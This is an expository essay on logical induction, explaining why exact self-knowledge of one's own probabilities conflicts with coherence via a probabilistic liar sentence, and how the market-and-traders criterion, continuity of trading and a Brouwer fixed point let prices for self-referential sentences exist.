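# How a reasoner can hold accurate beliefs about its own beliefs without paradox: introspection and self-trust in logical induction

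## Why exact beliefs about one's own beliefs lead to contradiction

Logical induction is a mathematical account of how a reasoner with limited computing power can assign probabilities to logical and arithmetical statements, and improve those probabilities as it has more time to think. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) introduced it to deal with logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that already follow from what the reasoner accepts, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd. Only further calculation can answer that question. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this kind of uncertainty, because it requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. A true claim about the digit follows from any premise, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a reasoner who obeyed this law would have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

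If the reasoner is a computer program, its probabilities are the outputs of a computation, so claims about them are mathematical claims, just like claims about the digits of π. For example, we can ask the reasoner how likely it is that it assigns a probability above 0.7 to the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. A good reasoner should answer such questions correctly, since they concern only its own state. But a short argument, closely related to the Liar paradox, shows that if a reasoner's language is rich enough for arithmetic, it cannot both obey the laws of probability and be certain of the exact value of each of its own probabilities.

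### The demand for self-knowledge

The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka proposed in 1962 that anyone who knows something also knows that she knows it. Garrabrant and colleagues list this principle among the properties people have wanted in a good reasoner, and report that it is popular among epistemic logicians, who study knowledge and belief formally. It is appealing partly because someone deciding whether to act on a belief or investigate further has to consult her own confidence, and if she misjudges it, she will stop investigating too early or too late.

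Probabilities of probabilities also come up in ordinary talk about the future. In *Self-Referential Probability*, Campbell-Moore (2016) borrows an example from the philosopher Haim Gaifman, in which a weather forecaster says there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and a 70% chance that later this evening the chance of rain will be 80%. A reasoner that plans around what it will learn needs such statements.

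Garrabrant and colleagues are unsure whether Hintikka's principle is right. People may have implicit knowledge that they don't know they have, and the principle has no obvious stopping place (does a person know that they know that they know that 1 = 1?).

Knowledge is something one either has or lacks. For degrees of belief, write P(φ) for the probability that the reasoner gives to the sentence φ. The natural counterpart of Hintikka's principle is then:

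If P(φ) = r, then P("P(φ) = r") = 1.

So a reasoner that gives φ the probability 0.3 is certain that it gives φ the probability 0.3. This is a stronger requirement than Hintikka's, since it covers every degree of belief. Campbell-Moore calls principles like it "seemingly harmless", and they cause no obvious problems for sentences about rain or prime numbers, but they do cause trouble when a sentence is about its own probability.

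### How a sentence of arithmetic can refer to itself

Arithmetic is enough to build self-referential sentences without phrases like "this sentence", so forbidding the reasoner from considering such phrases does not prevent the contradiction.

The method starts by coding sentences as numbers. Each sentence is a finite string of symbols, so we can choose a fixed rule that gives it its own number and lets a computer convert between the two. We write ⌜φ⌝ for the number of φ. Operations on sentences, such as putting "not" in front or replacing a variable by a numeral, then correspond to computable operations on numbers.

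Next, fix a theory Γ, meaning a consistent set of axioms strong enough to describe any computer program. Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers with addition, multiplication and induction, is strong enough. If a program with input a returns b, then Γ proves that it does. Γ therefore proves the facts about which number results from which substitution, and these are, under the code, facts about sentences. The diagonal lemma exploits this. It states that for every formula B(x) with one free variable there is a sentence ψ such that

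Γ proves: ψ ↔ B(⌜ψ⌝).

In words, ψ holds if and only if its own code number has the property B. The proof is short, and Campbell-Moore gives it in roughly the following form. Let sub(m, k) be the function that takes the code m of a formula with one free variable, puts the numeral for k in place of the variable, and returns the code of the resulting sentence. Consider the formula B(sub(v, v)), with v as its free variable, and let d be its code. Now let ψ be the sentence that results from putting d itself in place of v:

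ψ is the sentence B(sub(d, d)).

The number sub(d, d) is the code of the sentence we get by putting d into the formula with code d, and that sentence is ψ. Since sub is computable, Γ proves that sub(d, d) = ⌜ψ⌝, and the equivalence follows.

Sentences like ψ refer to themselves by description, as *Self-Reference and the Languages of Arithmetic* puts it, and not by name. ψ contains a recipe for calculating a number, and that number is provably ψ's own code. Such sentences can't be identified by their vocabulary, which is just that of arithmetic plus whatever property B expresses.

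### The Liar and Tarski's theorem

The Liar is the sentence "This sentence is not true." If it is true, then things are as it describes, so it is not true. If it is not true, then things are again as it describes, so it is true. For any formula proposed as a definition of truth in arithmetic, the diagonal lemma gives a similar sentence, and the same contradiction proves that no such formula exists.

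Alfred Tarski held that any adequate definition of truth must satisfy what logicians now call Schema T. Write T(⌜φ⌝) for "φ is true". The schema is then

φ ↔ T(⌜φ⌝), for every sentence φ.

For example, "2 + 2 = 4" is true if and only if 2 + 2 = 4. Applying the diagonal lemma to the formula "not T(x)" gives a sentence λ for which the theory proves λ ↔ not T(⌜λ⌝). Schema T, applied to λ, gives λ ↔ T(⌜λ⌝). Together, these imply that T(⌜λ⌝) holds if and only if it does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) states Tarski's theorem as the result that any theory that extends first-order arithmetic and contains Schema T is inconsistent. In particular, no formula of arithmetic applies to exactly the codes of the true sentences of arithmetic, because such a formula would satisfy the schema.

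Knowledge leads to the same difficulty. Richard Montague proved in 1963 that a theory of what is knowable is inconsistent if it extends arithmetic and contains four principles: whatever is knowable is true, this fact is itself knowable, the theorems of arithmetic are knowable, and the logical consequences of knowable things are knowable. The proof uses a sentence κ equivalent to "κ is not knowable". If κ were knowable, it would be true, and so not knowable. Hence κ is not knowable, which means that κ is true. But this reasoning uses only knowable premises, so κ is also knowable, which is a contradiction. The proof does not use Hintikka's principle, but it does depend on the assumption that whatever is knowable is true. Probabilities don't satisfy a similar assumption, since a reasoner can consistently give probability 0.9 to a false sentence, so the proof does not directly apply to a reasoner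 that uses probabilities.

### The argument with probabilities

Apply the diagonal lemma to the formula "P(x) < 1/2". It yields a sentence χ such that

Γ proves: χ ↔ P(χ) < 1/2.

(Corner marks are omitted from here on.) Campbell-Moore calls the same sentence the probabilistic liar and compares it with a case that needs no logic. Alice is up for promotion. Her insecure boss will promote her only if she lacks confidence, and she can't act well enough to fake it. She will get the promotion if and only if her degree of belief that she will get it is below 1/2. What should she believe?

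Suppose that P is coherent, meaning it obeys the laws of probability and assigns probability 1 to every theorem of Γ. Then provably equivalent sentences have the same probability, anything that provably follows from a sentence with probability 1 also has probability 1, and the negation of a sentence with probability 1 has probability 0. Suppose also that the reasoner has exact self-knowledge, in the sense of the principle above. Let r be the value of P(χ), which is either below 1/2 or at least 1/2.

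- If r is below 1/2, the reasoner is certain that P(χ) = r. It follows by simple arithmetic that P(χ) < 1/2, so the reasoner is certain of that too. But "P(χ) < 1/2" is provably equivalent to χ, so P(χ) = 1. And 1 is not below 1/2.
- If r is 1/2 or more, the reasoner is again certain that P(χ) = r. Now it follows that "P(χ) < 1/2" is false, so that sentence has probability 0. Since χ is equivalent to it, P(χ) = 0, which is below 1/2.

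No probability for χ satisfies both assumptions. If the reasoner assigns χ a probability of 0.3, it knows that it does, concludes that χ is true, and so should have assigned 1. If it assigns 1, it knows that it does, concludes that χ is false, and so should have assigned 0. A probability of 1/2 also fails, because 1/2 is not below 1/2, so a reasoner certain that it assigns 1/2 would be certain that χ is false.

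The argument only requires the reasoner to be certain which side of 1/2 P(χ) falls on, however close to 1/2 it is, not to know its exact value. Campbell-Moore's version of the theorem accordingly states the principle in terms of thresholds: if the probability of φ is at least r, the reasoner is certain that it is, and if the probability is below r, the reasoner is certain of that too.

Each half of that principle rules out one of the two cases. If we kept only the half about probabilities that reach the threshold, the reasoner still couldn't give χ a probability of 1/2 or more. But it could give χ a probability of 0.3 and remain unsure whether that probability was below 1/2. Then χ would be true and the reasoner would underrate it, but there would be no contradiction.

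This escape has a limit, which matters because Hintikka's own principle is one-sided, requiring people to be aware of what they know but not of what they fail to know. Its counterpart for certainty is that if P(φ) = 1, then P("P(φ) = 1") = 1. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) proves that even this principle is inconsistent with a basic set of axioms for probability if the reasoner must be certain of everything the combined system proves. The proof uses a sentence equivalent to "my probability is not 1". If the reasoner were certain of this sentence, it would be certain of being certain, and hence certain of the sentence's negation as well, which coherence forbids. So the reasoner is not certain of it. But the system has now proved that the reasoner is not certain of the sentence, which is equivalent to the sentence itself, so the reasoner must be certain of it. The contradiction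 requires the reasoner to be certain of the principle as well as conform to it.

### Truth and computed numbers

The sentence χ looks like the Liar, but it can have a definite truth value, whereas no truth value for the Liar fits Schema T. Suppose that a program computes P. If it prints 0.3 when run on χ, the number is below 1/2 and χ is true. If it prints 0.6, χ is false. Neither result produces a contradiction in arithmetic. A contradiction appears only when one adds demands on how the number should relate to the reasoner's other numbers. This is why *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of logical induction, suggests that χ, which is true if and only if the reasoner finds it unlikely, is perhaps closest to the paradox of the unexpected hanging, in which a judge tells a prisoner that he will hang on a day when he does not expect it.

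Tarski's theorem does not stop a language from describing the probabilities of a reasoner who uses that language. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) quotes Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász as saying that a language cannot contain its own truth predicate but can contain its own "subjective probability" function.

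*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) considers probability functions in a framework due to Gaifman and Snir, where the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on fix the facts of arithmetic, so every arithmetical truth has probability 1. No formula of arithmetic can define such a function over the whole language, since "P(φ) = 1" would then define arithmetical truth, which no arithmetical formula can do. The output of a computer program is always definable in arithmetic, so a computable reasoner must be less than certain of some arithmetical truths.

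If a program computes P, and P(φ) = r, then Γ proves that P(φ) = r, because Γ proves the correct result of every finished computation. A coherent reasoner is certain of every theorem of Γ, so it is certain that P(φ) = r. A coherent, computable reasoner would therefore have exact knowledge of its own beliefs. Because coherence and exact self-knowledge lead to a contradiction over χ, no computable assignment of probabilities is fully coherent over Γ. A computable reasoner therefore has to be somewhat incoherent at every moment, and cannot avoid the contradiction by staying coherent and being uncertain about its own beliefs.

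### What can give way

The contradiction rests on coherence, exact self-knowledge and unrestricted self-reference, and one can weaken any of them.

One can restrict self-reference by following Tarski and dividing the language into levels, where each level describes only the probabilities of sentences in the levels below it, so that χ never arises. Campbell-Moore objects that this is too restrictive, because ordinary speakers do not have a separate notion of probability for each level. An alternative that treats "the probability that" as an operator on sentences, like "not", cannot easily express general claims such as "Chris has some degrees of belief strictly between 0 and 1". Changing the language would not help Alice either, because her predicament comes from her boss. Egan and Elga argued in 2005 that a rational person in her position should refuse to believe the connection between her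 confidence and her promotion. Campbell-Moore replies that this option is not available for χ, because the connection there is a theorem of arithmetic.

In 2013, the philosopher Michael Caie used the conflict with self-knowledge to argue that rational degrees of belief need not obey the laws of probability. Campbell-Moore also gives up the classical laws, though more cautiously.

A reasoner can give up exact self-knowledge and lose very little. Christiano and his co-authors let the reasoner be certain that one of its probabilities lies strictly between two bounds whenever it does, without requiring certainty about the exact value. A reasoner whose probability for χ is exactly 1/2 can then be sure that this probability lies between 0.499 and 0.501 but unsure whether it is below 1/2. The contradiction depended on the reasoner knowing whether it was below 1/2.

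Logical induction relaxes both coherence and exactness but keeps self-reference. Its probabilities change from day to day. On any given day, they may violate the laws of probability, and the reasoner's beliefs about them may be wrong. These errors shrink over time on any sequence of sentences that is easy enough to generate. On a sequence of sentences like χ, one for each day, the probabilities approach the threshold of 1/2.

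## Beliefs as market prices: the logical induction criterion

A reasoner that gives up coherence needs another standard, because without one any set of numbers would do as its beliefs. The classical argument for coherence suggests one. Frank Ramsey (1931) and Bruno de Finetti (1937) argued that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability, because anyone whose degrees of belief break them will accept a set of bets, called a Dutch book, that loses money whatever happens. For example, someone who gives 60% to rain and 60% to no rain, and treats these figures as fair prices for bets that pay $1, will buy both bets for $1.20 and get back exactly $1 whether or not it rains.

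"Whatever happens" means in every logically possible outcome, so this argument, like the laws of probability, leaves no room for uncertainty about logical facts. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, and a reasoner who hasn't calculated it sells a bet for 10 cents that pays $1 if the digit is 7. A bookie who has calculated it buys the bet and collects $1. The digit is 7 in every logically possible outcome, so the reasoner was bound to lose, and this single bet was a Dutch book against her. She could have avoided it only by charging $1. The philosopher Ellery Eells noted in 1990 that the bookie only has to know one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't, so avoiding every Dutch book requires knowing all of logic's consequences.

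Some earlier proposals let a reasoner ignore the consequences of an implication until she has proved it. Garrabrant and colleagues object that these proposals don't specify what probabilities she should have before the proof, when she may already suspect a connection. Eells, and Ian Hacking before him, wanted a weaker Dutch book requirement that a reasoner with limited time could meet. Logical induction provides one by limiting how much the bettors can compute and by valuing their bets according to the proofs found so far.

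### Prices, proofs and possible worlds

Most people know at once that 1 + 1 is even, but they have to count before they can say whether a long row of ones adds up to an even number. To separate what a reasoner already believes from what she could still work out, Garrabrant and colleagues imagine her recording her beliefs in a spreadsheet with a row for every sentence and a column for every day. On day n, she fills in column n with a number between 0 and 1 for each sentence.

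The entry for φ, written P_n(φ), is her probability for φ on day n. It is also the price in dollars at which she will buy or sell, on that day, a share that pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false. The sequence of columns P_1, P_2, P_3 and so on is a market, and some program must be able to compute it.

A separate program, called a deductive process, supplies the sentences proved so far in a theory Γ, such as Peano arithmetic. On each day n, it produces a finite list of proved sentences, D_n, which includes everything on the previous day's list. For instance, D_n could contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. Every theorem then gets onto the list eventually, but one whose shortest proof has a billion characters doesn't appear until day one billion. The reasoner tries to price such theorems well long before then.

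To value shares in unproved sentences, we have to consider the ways those sentences could turn out. A world is an assignment of "true" or "false" to every sentence. It is possible on day n if everything in D_n is true in it and it follows the rules of logic for words like "not", "and" and "or". For example, φ and "not φ" can't both be true in it. Nothing else is required, so 1 + 1 = 2 is false in some possible worlds until the deductive process has listed enough sentences to rule those worlds out.

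As the list grows, it rules out more worlds, and the worlds it never rules out are those consistent with Γ. No program can tell in general whether a world is consistent with Γ, but a program can check whether truth values for finitely many sentences fit today's list. The possible worlds on a given day therefore reflect what the deductive process has established so far, not everything that follows from Γ.

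### Traders

A trader is a strategy for betting against the reasoner. For each day, it specifies which sentences to buy or sell shares in, and how many, based on the prices up to and including that day. Selling a share without owning it means promising to pay $1 if the sentence is true.

Garrabrant and colleagues give an example in which "1 + 1 = 2" costs 90 cents, "1 + 1 ≠ 2" costs 5 cents, and Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, costs 98 cents. A trader buys four shares of the first sentence, sells three of the second and sells one of the third. It pays $3.60 and receives $1.13, so it spends $2.47. What its holdings are worth depends on the world:

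- If 1 + 1 = 2 and Goldbach's conjecture is false, the four shares pay $4 and the trader owes nothing, so it is $1.53 ahead.
- If 1 + 1 = 2 and the conjecture is true, it owes $1 and is 53 cents ahead.
- If 1 + 1 ≠ 2 and the conjecture is true, its shares are worthless and it owes $4, so it is $6.47 behind.

Once "1 + 1 = 2" is on the list of proved sentences, the third outcome is no longer possible.

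The size of each trade has to vary continuously with the prices, which makes it possible to find prices for paradoxical sentences. For example, one trader buys shares of φ and sells the same number of shares of "not not φ", with that number equal to the difference between their prices in dollars. If φ costs 40 cents and "not not φ" costs 50 cents, the trader buys a tenth of a share of φ for 4 cents and sells a tenth of a share of "not not φ" for 5 cents. The two holdings cancel out in every possible world, so the trader keeps 1 cent. As the difference between the prices shrinks to zero, so does the size of the trades.

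The criterion only concerns traders that are efficiently computable. A trader is efficiently computable if a program can write down its strategy for day n in a number of steps that grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n² or 10n³. Similarly, a sequence of sentences is efficiently computable if a program can write down the nth sentence that quickly, even if finding out whether the sentence is true takes far longer. The reasoner's own program must eventually finish computing each day's prices, but it has no such time limit and can take much longer than any of these traders.

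*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* notes that the polynomial time limit on traders is not crucial. With a stricter limit, the reasoner could run faster but would learn fewer patterns.

A trader's strategy is a formula with places for the prices, built from simple operations such as adding, multiplying and taking the larger of two numbers. The trader has to write the formula down quickly, but it doesn't have to calculate the prices, because the market fills them in. A sequence of numbers is market-generable if we can obtain it in this way. The sequence P_1(φ_1), P_2(φ_2) and so on is market-generable whenever the sentences φ_n are efficiently computable, although calculating these prices from scratch could take far longer than polynomial time. Several of the theorems about self-knowledge allow market-generable numbers as thresholds, so they apply to questions such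 as whether the reasoner's price for φ_n is above its price for ψ_n.

### Exploitation and the criterion

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share every day. The sentence enters the list of proved sentences on day 100, and nothing before then settles it. By day 99 the trader has spent $49.50 on 99 shares. It is $49.50 ahead in the possible worlds where the sentence is true and $49.50 behind in the others. On day 100, only the worlds where the sentence is true remain, and the trader's 100 shares, which cost $50, are worth $100 in all of them. The trader gains another 50 cents every day after that, although its possible losses never exceeded $49.50.

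The general definition considers the trader's net worth on every day, in every world that is possible on that day. Let W(T_1 + … + T_n) be the value, in world W, of all the shares and cash the trader has accumulated by day n, with debts counted as negative. The trader exploits the market if the set

{ W(T_1 + … + T_n) : n is any day, and W is possible on day n }

has a lower bound but no upper bound. The logical induction criterion is then:

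A market is a logical inductor, relative to a deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process.

The lower bound excludes traders who are just gambling. If Γ neither proves nor refutes φ, a trader who buys a share of φ for 50 cents every day does not exploit the market, because its possible losses grow without limit along with its possible gains.

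A trader can exploit the market without its gains ever becoming certain. Suppose the price of an undecided sentence φ sinks towards 0. A trader with $1 can spend 50 cents when the price falls below 1/2, 25 cents when it falls below 1/4, and so on, getting at least one share each time. It can't lose more than its dollar, but the worlds where φ is true are never ruled out, and in those worlds its net worth grows without limit, so it exploits the market. The price that a logical inductor gives to an undecided sentence therefore can't approach 0, and by a similar argument it can't approach 1.

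A trader can also make a guaranteed profit from sentences that the deductive process never settles. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten shares of ψ at 30 cents cost $5. If "φ or ψ" is on the list of proved sentences, the shares are worth at least $10 in every possible world, even if Γ proves neither φ nor ψ.

This requirement is weaker than the classical one in two ways. The reasoner can lose money to a trader that needs too much time to work out its strategy, such as one that calculates distant digits of π before betting on them. It can also make any finite number of mistakes. If we set all of a logical inductor's prices on day 23 to zero, it is still a logical inductor, because each trader can make only a finite profit that day.

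But the criterion is stricter than the classical requirement when it comes to undecided sentences. The laws of probability allow a reasoner to give probability 0 to a sentence that might be true, whereas a logical inductor's price for an undecided sentence can't converge to 0.

### Learning a pattern before the proofs arrive

It is easy to write a program that is eventually right about every theorem. It can give each sentence the price 0 and change this to 1 when a proof appears. But such a program never anticipates a proof. A logical inductor does, and the basic result about this is provability induction:

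If φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, … is an efficiently computable sequence of theorems of Γ, then P_n(φ_n) approaches 1 as n grows.

Likewise, if Γ refutes every sentence in the sequence, P_n(φ_n) approaches 0.

For example, suppose a slow program prg outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but Γ can't prove this in general. Γ can still prove each sentence "prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2" separately, by working through the computation for that n. If this takes the deductive process 2^n days, it will settle the sentence about input 40 after about a trillion days. The sentences themselves are quick to write down, so the sequence is efficiently computable. By provability induction, the price of the nth sentence on day n therefore approaches 1, even though the deductive process takes 2^n days to prove it.

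To see why, suppose that P_n(φ_n) were below 90 cents on infinitely many days. A trader could wait for such a day, buy one share of φ_n, and hold it until the deductive process listed φ_n. The share would then be worth $1 in every possible world, so the trader would have gained at least 10 cents. It could then do the same with another underpriced sentence. Since it would hold only one unproved share at a time, it would never risk more than 90 cents, but its gains would grow without limit.

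A logical inductor doesn't allow this, so the price is below 90 cents on only finitely many days. The same argument works for 99 cents, or any other price below $1. (The full proof uses a continuous version of this trader.)

The trader has to wait for each proof. If it bought a share every time it saw a low price, its unproved shares could pile up faster than the proofs arrived, and its possible losses would be unlimited. It only has to write down the sentences, read their prices and check the growing list of proofs, so it doesn't need to prove anything itself or understand prg.

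Garrabrant and colleagues compare the reasoner to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who received many unproved claims from Srinivasa Ramanujan. In their telling, Hardy verified enough of them to start trusting new ones that he could not yet prove.

Provability induction also covers sentences later in the list than the nth on day n. If a program can efficiently write down φ_1, φ_2, φ_3 and so on, it can do the same for every second sentence, or for just φ_1, φ_4, φ_9 and so on. Provability induction applies to these sequences too, so the price of φ_(n²) on day n also approaches 1.

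Another theorem, persistence of knowledge, ensures that prices that have become accurate in this way stay accurate. Suppose p_n is an efficiently computable sequence of probabilities, and the difference between p_n and the price that φ_n eventually settles at approaches 0 as n grows. Then the largest difference between P_m(φ_n) and p_n on any day m ≥ n also approaches 0. For a sequence of theorems, every p_n is 1, so for large n the price of φ_n is close to 1 from day n onwards.

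In some sequences, no efficient method can predict which sentences are true. Suppose φ_n says that a certain extremely remote digit of π is a 7, and the digit is further out for each larger n. If these digits look random to every efficient method that can also use the market's prices, then P_n(φ_n) approaches 10%. After the deductive process works out a digit, the price of that sentence goes to 0 or 1. Persistence of knowledge doesn't apply, because no efficient program can produce the sequence of eventual 0 and 1 prices.

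The reasoner also learns how sentences are related before it knows which of them are true. As n grows, the sum of its day-n prices for "prg(n) = 0", "prg(n) = 1" and "prg(n) = 2" approaches $1. If the sum were above $1.10 infinitely often, a trader could repeatedly sell one share of each, wait until it was certain to owe exactly $1, and keep the difference. The reasoner's prices therefore come close to obeying the laws of probability on any pattern of this kind, although they may break those laws elsewhere.

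All these guarantees are about sequences, and none implies that the price of a particular sentence on a particular day is reasonable. Provability induction implies that the error is below 1% after some day N, but it puts no limit on how late N can be. A single sentence belongs to many sequences. For instance, "prg(32) = 17" belongs to one sequence in which the input varies and another in which the output varies, and the patterns in both affect its price. But the reasoner may not have learned any of these patterns by the day we ask.

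### Where the prices settle

The price of each sentence φ converges to a limit, written P_∞(φ). If the price instead kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents forever, a trader could exploit the market by repeatedly buying a share at the lower price and selling it at the higher one. The trader would gain at least 20 cents each time while risking no more than 40 cents.

The limiting prices are coherent. Theorems have price 1, refutable sentences have price 0, and if Γ proves that φ and ψ are not both true, the price of "φ or ψ" is the sum of their prices. The limiting prices therefore define a probability distribution over the worlds consistent with Γ. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that Abram Demski described a computable procedure with a coherent limit in 2012. They think the main advantage of logical induction is that its prices become reasonable early.

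No computable assignment of probabilities is fully coherent over Γ, so no program can compute P_∞, and the reasoner's prices on any day differ from it somewhere. P_∞ also does not bring back the contradiction about self-knowledge, because it can be certain about each day's prices without having exact knowledge of itself. A sentence about the price of φ on day 5, for example, is about P_5, which is a different assignment from P_∞.

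### Sentences about the reasoner's own prices

The sentence "P_n(φ_n) > 0.7" says that the reasoner's price for φ_n on day n is above 70 cents. We can write it quickly, without running the reasoner's program, by inserting the number n and the sentence φ_n into a description of the program in the language of arithmetic. Running the program may take a very long time, but it does finish, so Γ can prove or refute the sentence. Like the sentences about prg, sentences about the reasoner's prices are therefore easy to write and slow to check, but have a definite answer.

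Suppose that the price of φ_n on day n is always above 70 cents. Then the sentences "P_n(φ_n) > 0.7" form an efficiently computable sequence of theorems. By provability induction, the prices of these sentences on day n approach 1, so the reasoner becomes nearly certain of these facts about its current beliefs, even if the deductive process will confirm them only much later. If the price of φ_n on day n is never above 70 cents, the reasoner becomes nearly certain that the price is not above 70 cents. On a particular day, the reasoner may still be wrong about the price of φ_n, because it may not yet have learned how the sentence "P_n(φ_n) > 0.7" relates to its program.

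In general, the price of φ_n will be above 70 cents on some days and below it on others, a case that provability induction alone doesn't cover. But a trader can read the price from the market. If it is 90 cents, the sentence "P_n(φ_n) > 0.7" is true, and the trader can buy shares in that sentence if they are cheap. If it is 40 cents, the sentence is false, and the trader can sell. The trader has difficulty only when the price of φ_n is very close to 70 cents, because it can't switch suddenly from selling to buying as the price crosses that value.

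## How a price can exist for a sentence about that price

A program that computes a logical inductor's prices has to account for what the traders would do at those prices, because it must not leave any efficient trader a way to exploit them. But what a trader buys on day n depends on the prices on day n, so the prices and the trades depend on each other.

With a paradoxical sentence, the payoff depends on the price as well. Let χ_n be a sentence such that

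Γ proves: χ_n ↔ P_n(χ_n) < 0.8.

A share of χ_n pays $1 if its price on day n is below 80 cents, and nothing otherwise. If the program sets the price at 79 cents, χ_n is true, and a trader makes 21 cents on every share it buys. If the program sets the price at 80 cents, χ_n is false, and a trader makes 80 cents on every share it sells.

Hiding the day's prices from the traders would break the first circle. In many methods for combining expert advice, each expert predicts without seeing the combined prediction. Garrabrant and colleagues instead show the traders the prices so that a trader can profit from inconsistent prices without predicting anything, and can bet on sentences about the prices.

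### Why traders must be continuous

In an invented example, a trader buys one share of χ_n if the price is below 80 cents and sells one share if the price is 80 cents or more. A program raises the price whenever the trader buys and lowers it whenever the trader sells. The program can't stop at any price below 80 cents, because the trader buys there, or at any price of 80 cents or more, because the trader sells there. The coherent reasoner who knows its own probabilities exactly has the same difficulty, because every probability for χ is a reason to move to 0 or 1.

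The trader causes this problem by switching from buying to selling without passing through zero. This is why trades have to vary continuously with the prices. If a continuous trader buys at one price and sells at a higher one, there is a price in between at which it does neither.

Traders still need some way to test whether one number is above another. They can use a ramp indicator, which rises from 0 to 1 over a small interval of width δ:

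- Ind_δ(x > y) = 0 if x ≤ y
- Ind_δ(x > y) = (x − y)/δ if y < x ≤ y + δ
- Ind_δ(x > y) = 1 if x > y + δ

Similarly, the indicator Ind_δ(x < y) is 0 when x is at least y and reaches 1 when x is δ below y. A ramp indicator is 0 when its inequality is false, and between 0 and 1 when the inequality holds by less than δ.

If v is the price of χ_n, a continuous version of the trader above can order

Ind_0.01(v < 0.8) − Ind_0.01(v > 0.8)

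shares, where a negative order is a sale. This is the same as (0.8 − v)/0.01, cut off at 1 and −1. The trader buys a full share at 79 cents or less, half a share at 79.5 cents and nothing at 80 cents, and it sells half a share at 80.5 cents.

Garrabrant and colleagues describe continuity as giving traders only finite-precision access to the prices. In the example, moving the price by a hundredth of a cent changes the order by only a hundredth of a share. The trader can use a smaller δ on later days to distinguish prices more finely, but on any given day some price changes are too small to affect its order much.

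Traders' formulas are always continuous because they are built from continuous operations, such as adding, multiplying and taking the larger of two numbers. Traders can also divide, but only by a number that is at least 1, because 1/x jumps at zero.

Continuity costs the traders some profit, but usually not the ability to exploit a bad market. Recall the trader that exploits a price that keeps falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents. A continuous version that currently holds H shares, with H between 0 and 1, can order

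(1 − H) · Ind_0.05(v < 0.45) − H · Ind_0.05(v > 0.55)

shares. When the price falls below 40 cents, this brings its holding up to one share, and when the price rises above 60 cents, it sells everything. It never buys above 45 cents or sells below 55 cents, so it makes at least 10 cents on each share. The abrupt version is sure of 20 cents, but the profits of both grow without limit.

Garrabrant and colleagues think the market needs something like continuity to have accurate beliefs about itself, because the abrupt trader leaves no stable price for χ_n. But they mention other ways to set up the market. For example, traders might receive random truth values for sentences instead of seeing prices, with each sentence coming up "true" with probability equal to its price.

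*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* gives a different explanation of how logical induction avoids the paradoxes, which is that beliefs can be probabilistic. Continuous trading and probabilistic beliefs both matter. If the only possible prices were $0 and $1, even the continuous trader would buy χ_n at $0 and sell it at $1, with no price in between where it could stop.

### Forecasts that no continuous bettor can beat

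*Defensive forecasting* uses the same idea to prove a simpler result about a forecasting game with three players. In each round, Skeptic announces how much to bet on an event as a continuous function of the forecast. Forecaster then announces a probability, and Reality decides whether the event happens. Forecaster has a strategy that prevents Skeptic's capital from ever growing, whatever Reality does.

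If Skeptic's rule gives a bet of zero at some probability, Forecaster announces that probability and Skeptic wins nothing. If the bet is never zero, then by continuity it is always for the event or always against it. If it is always for the event, Forecaster announces 1, so Skeptic pays the full dollar for each share and can't gain. If it is always against the event, Forecaster announces 0, and Skeptic again can't gain.

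Reality moves last, so it can see the forecast before choosing the outcome that fits it worst. The sentence χ_n behaves like this because it is true exactly when its price is low. Forecaster's strategy still works because Skeptic gains nothing in either outcome.

The restriction to continuous rules may exclude little. *Defensive forecasting* reports that the betting strategies its authors had earlier constructed to enforce several key laws of probability were all continuous, and it conjectures that every natural result of classical probability theory leads to a continuous strategy.

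*Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007) proves that the result also holds under a weaker condition. The bettor's gain in a given outcome can jump as the forecast changes, but its value at the jump can't be higher than the values on either side. The abrupt trader in χ_n fails even this condition, because if χ_n is false, the trader loses almost 80 cents at prices just below 80 cents but gains 80 cents at exactly 80 cents.

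### The fixed point

A logical inductor has to price many sentences at once. *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols* extends the forecasting result to forecasts that consist of many numbers, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove a similar result for markets, which they call the Fixed Point Lemma:

For any trading strategy T for day n, and any prices on earlier days, there are prices for day n at which T makes no profit in any world.

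"Any world" here means any assignment of truth values at all, including those that the deductive process has already ruled out.

The proof starts from the fact that T trades in only finitely many sentences, say k of them. All other sentences can have the price 0. A set of prices for the k sentences is then a list of k numbers between 0 and 1, or a point in a k-dimensional cube. Garrabrant and colleagues define a rule that adjusts these prices:

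new price of φ = old price of φ + number of shares of φ that T orders at the old prices, cut off at 0 and 1.

If φ costs 30 cents and T orders 0.2 shares, the new price is 50 cents. If T orders three shares instead, the new price is $1. Adding a price to a number of shares is odd, as Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge, but the rule only has to be continuous and leave prices unchanged in the right places.

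Brouwer's fixed point theorem states that any continuous map from such a cube to itself leaves at least one point where it is. For a single sentence, the rule can't lower a price of 0 or raise a price of 1, so the adjustment is positive or zero at 0 and negative or zero at 1. Since the adjustment changes continuously with the price, it must be zero at some price. For the abrupt trader in χ_n, the rule sends every price below 80 cents to $1 and every other price to $0, so no price stays where it is.

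With several sentences, the order for one can depend on the prices of the others, so the proof needs the full theorem. The earlier trader, for example, buys the cheaper of φ and "not not φ" and sells the other, in amounts equal to the difference in price. If φ costs 40 cents and "not not φ" costs 50 cents, the adjustment rule raises the first price to 50 cents and lowers the second to 40 cents. With this trader, the rule always swaps the two prices, so the fixed points are the cases where they are equal. If the prices start out unequal, applying the rule repeatedly swaps them forever and never reaches a fixed point. The theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists, but the adjustment rule isn't a method for finding it.

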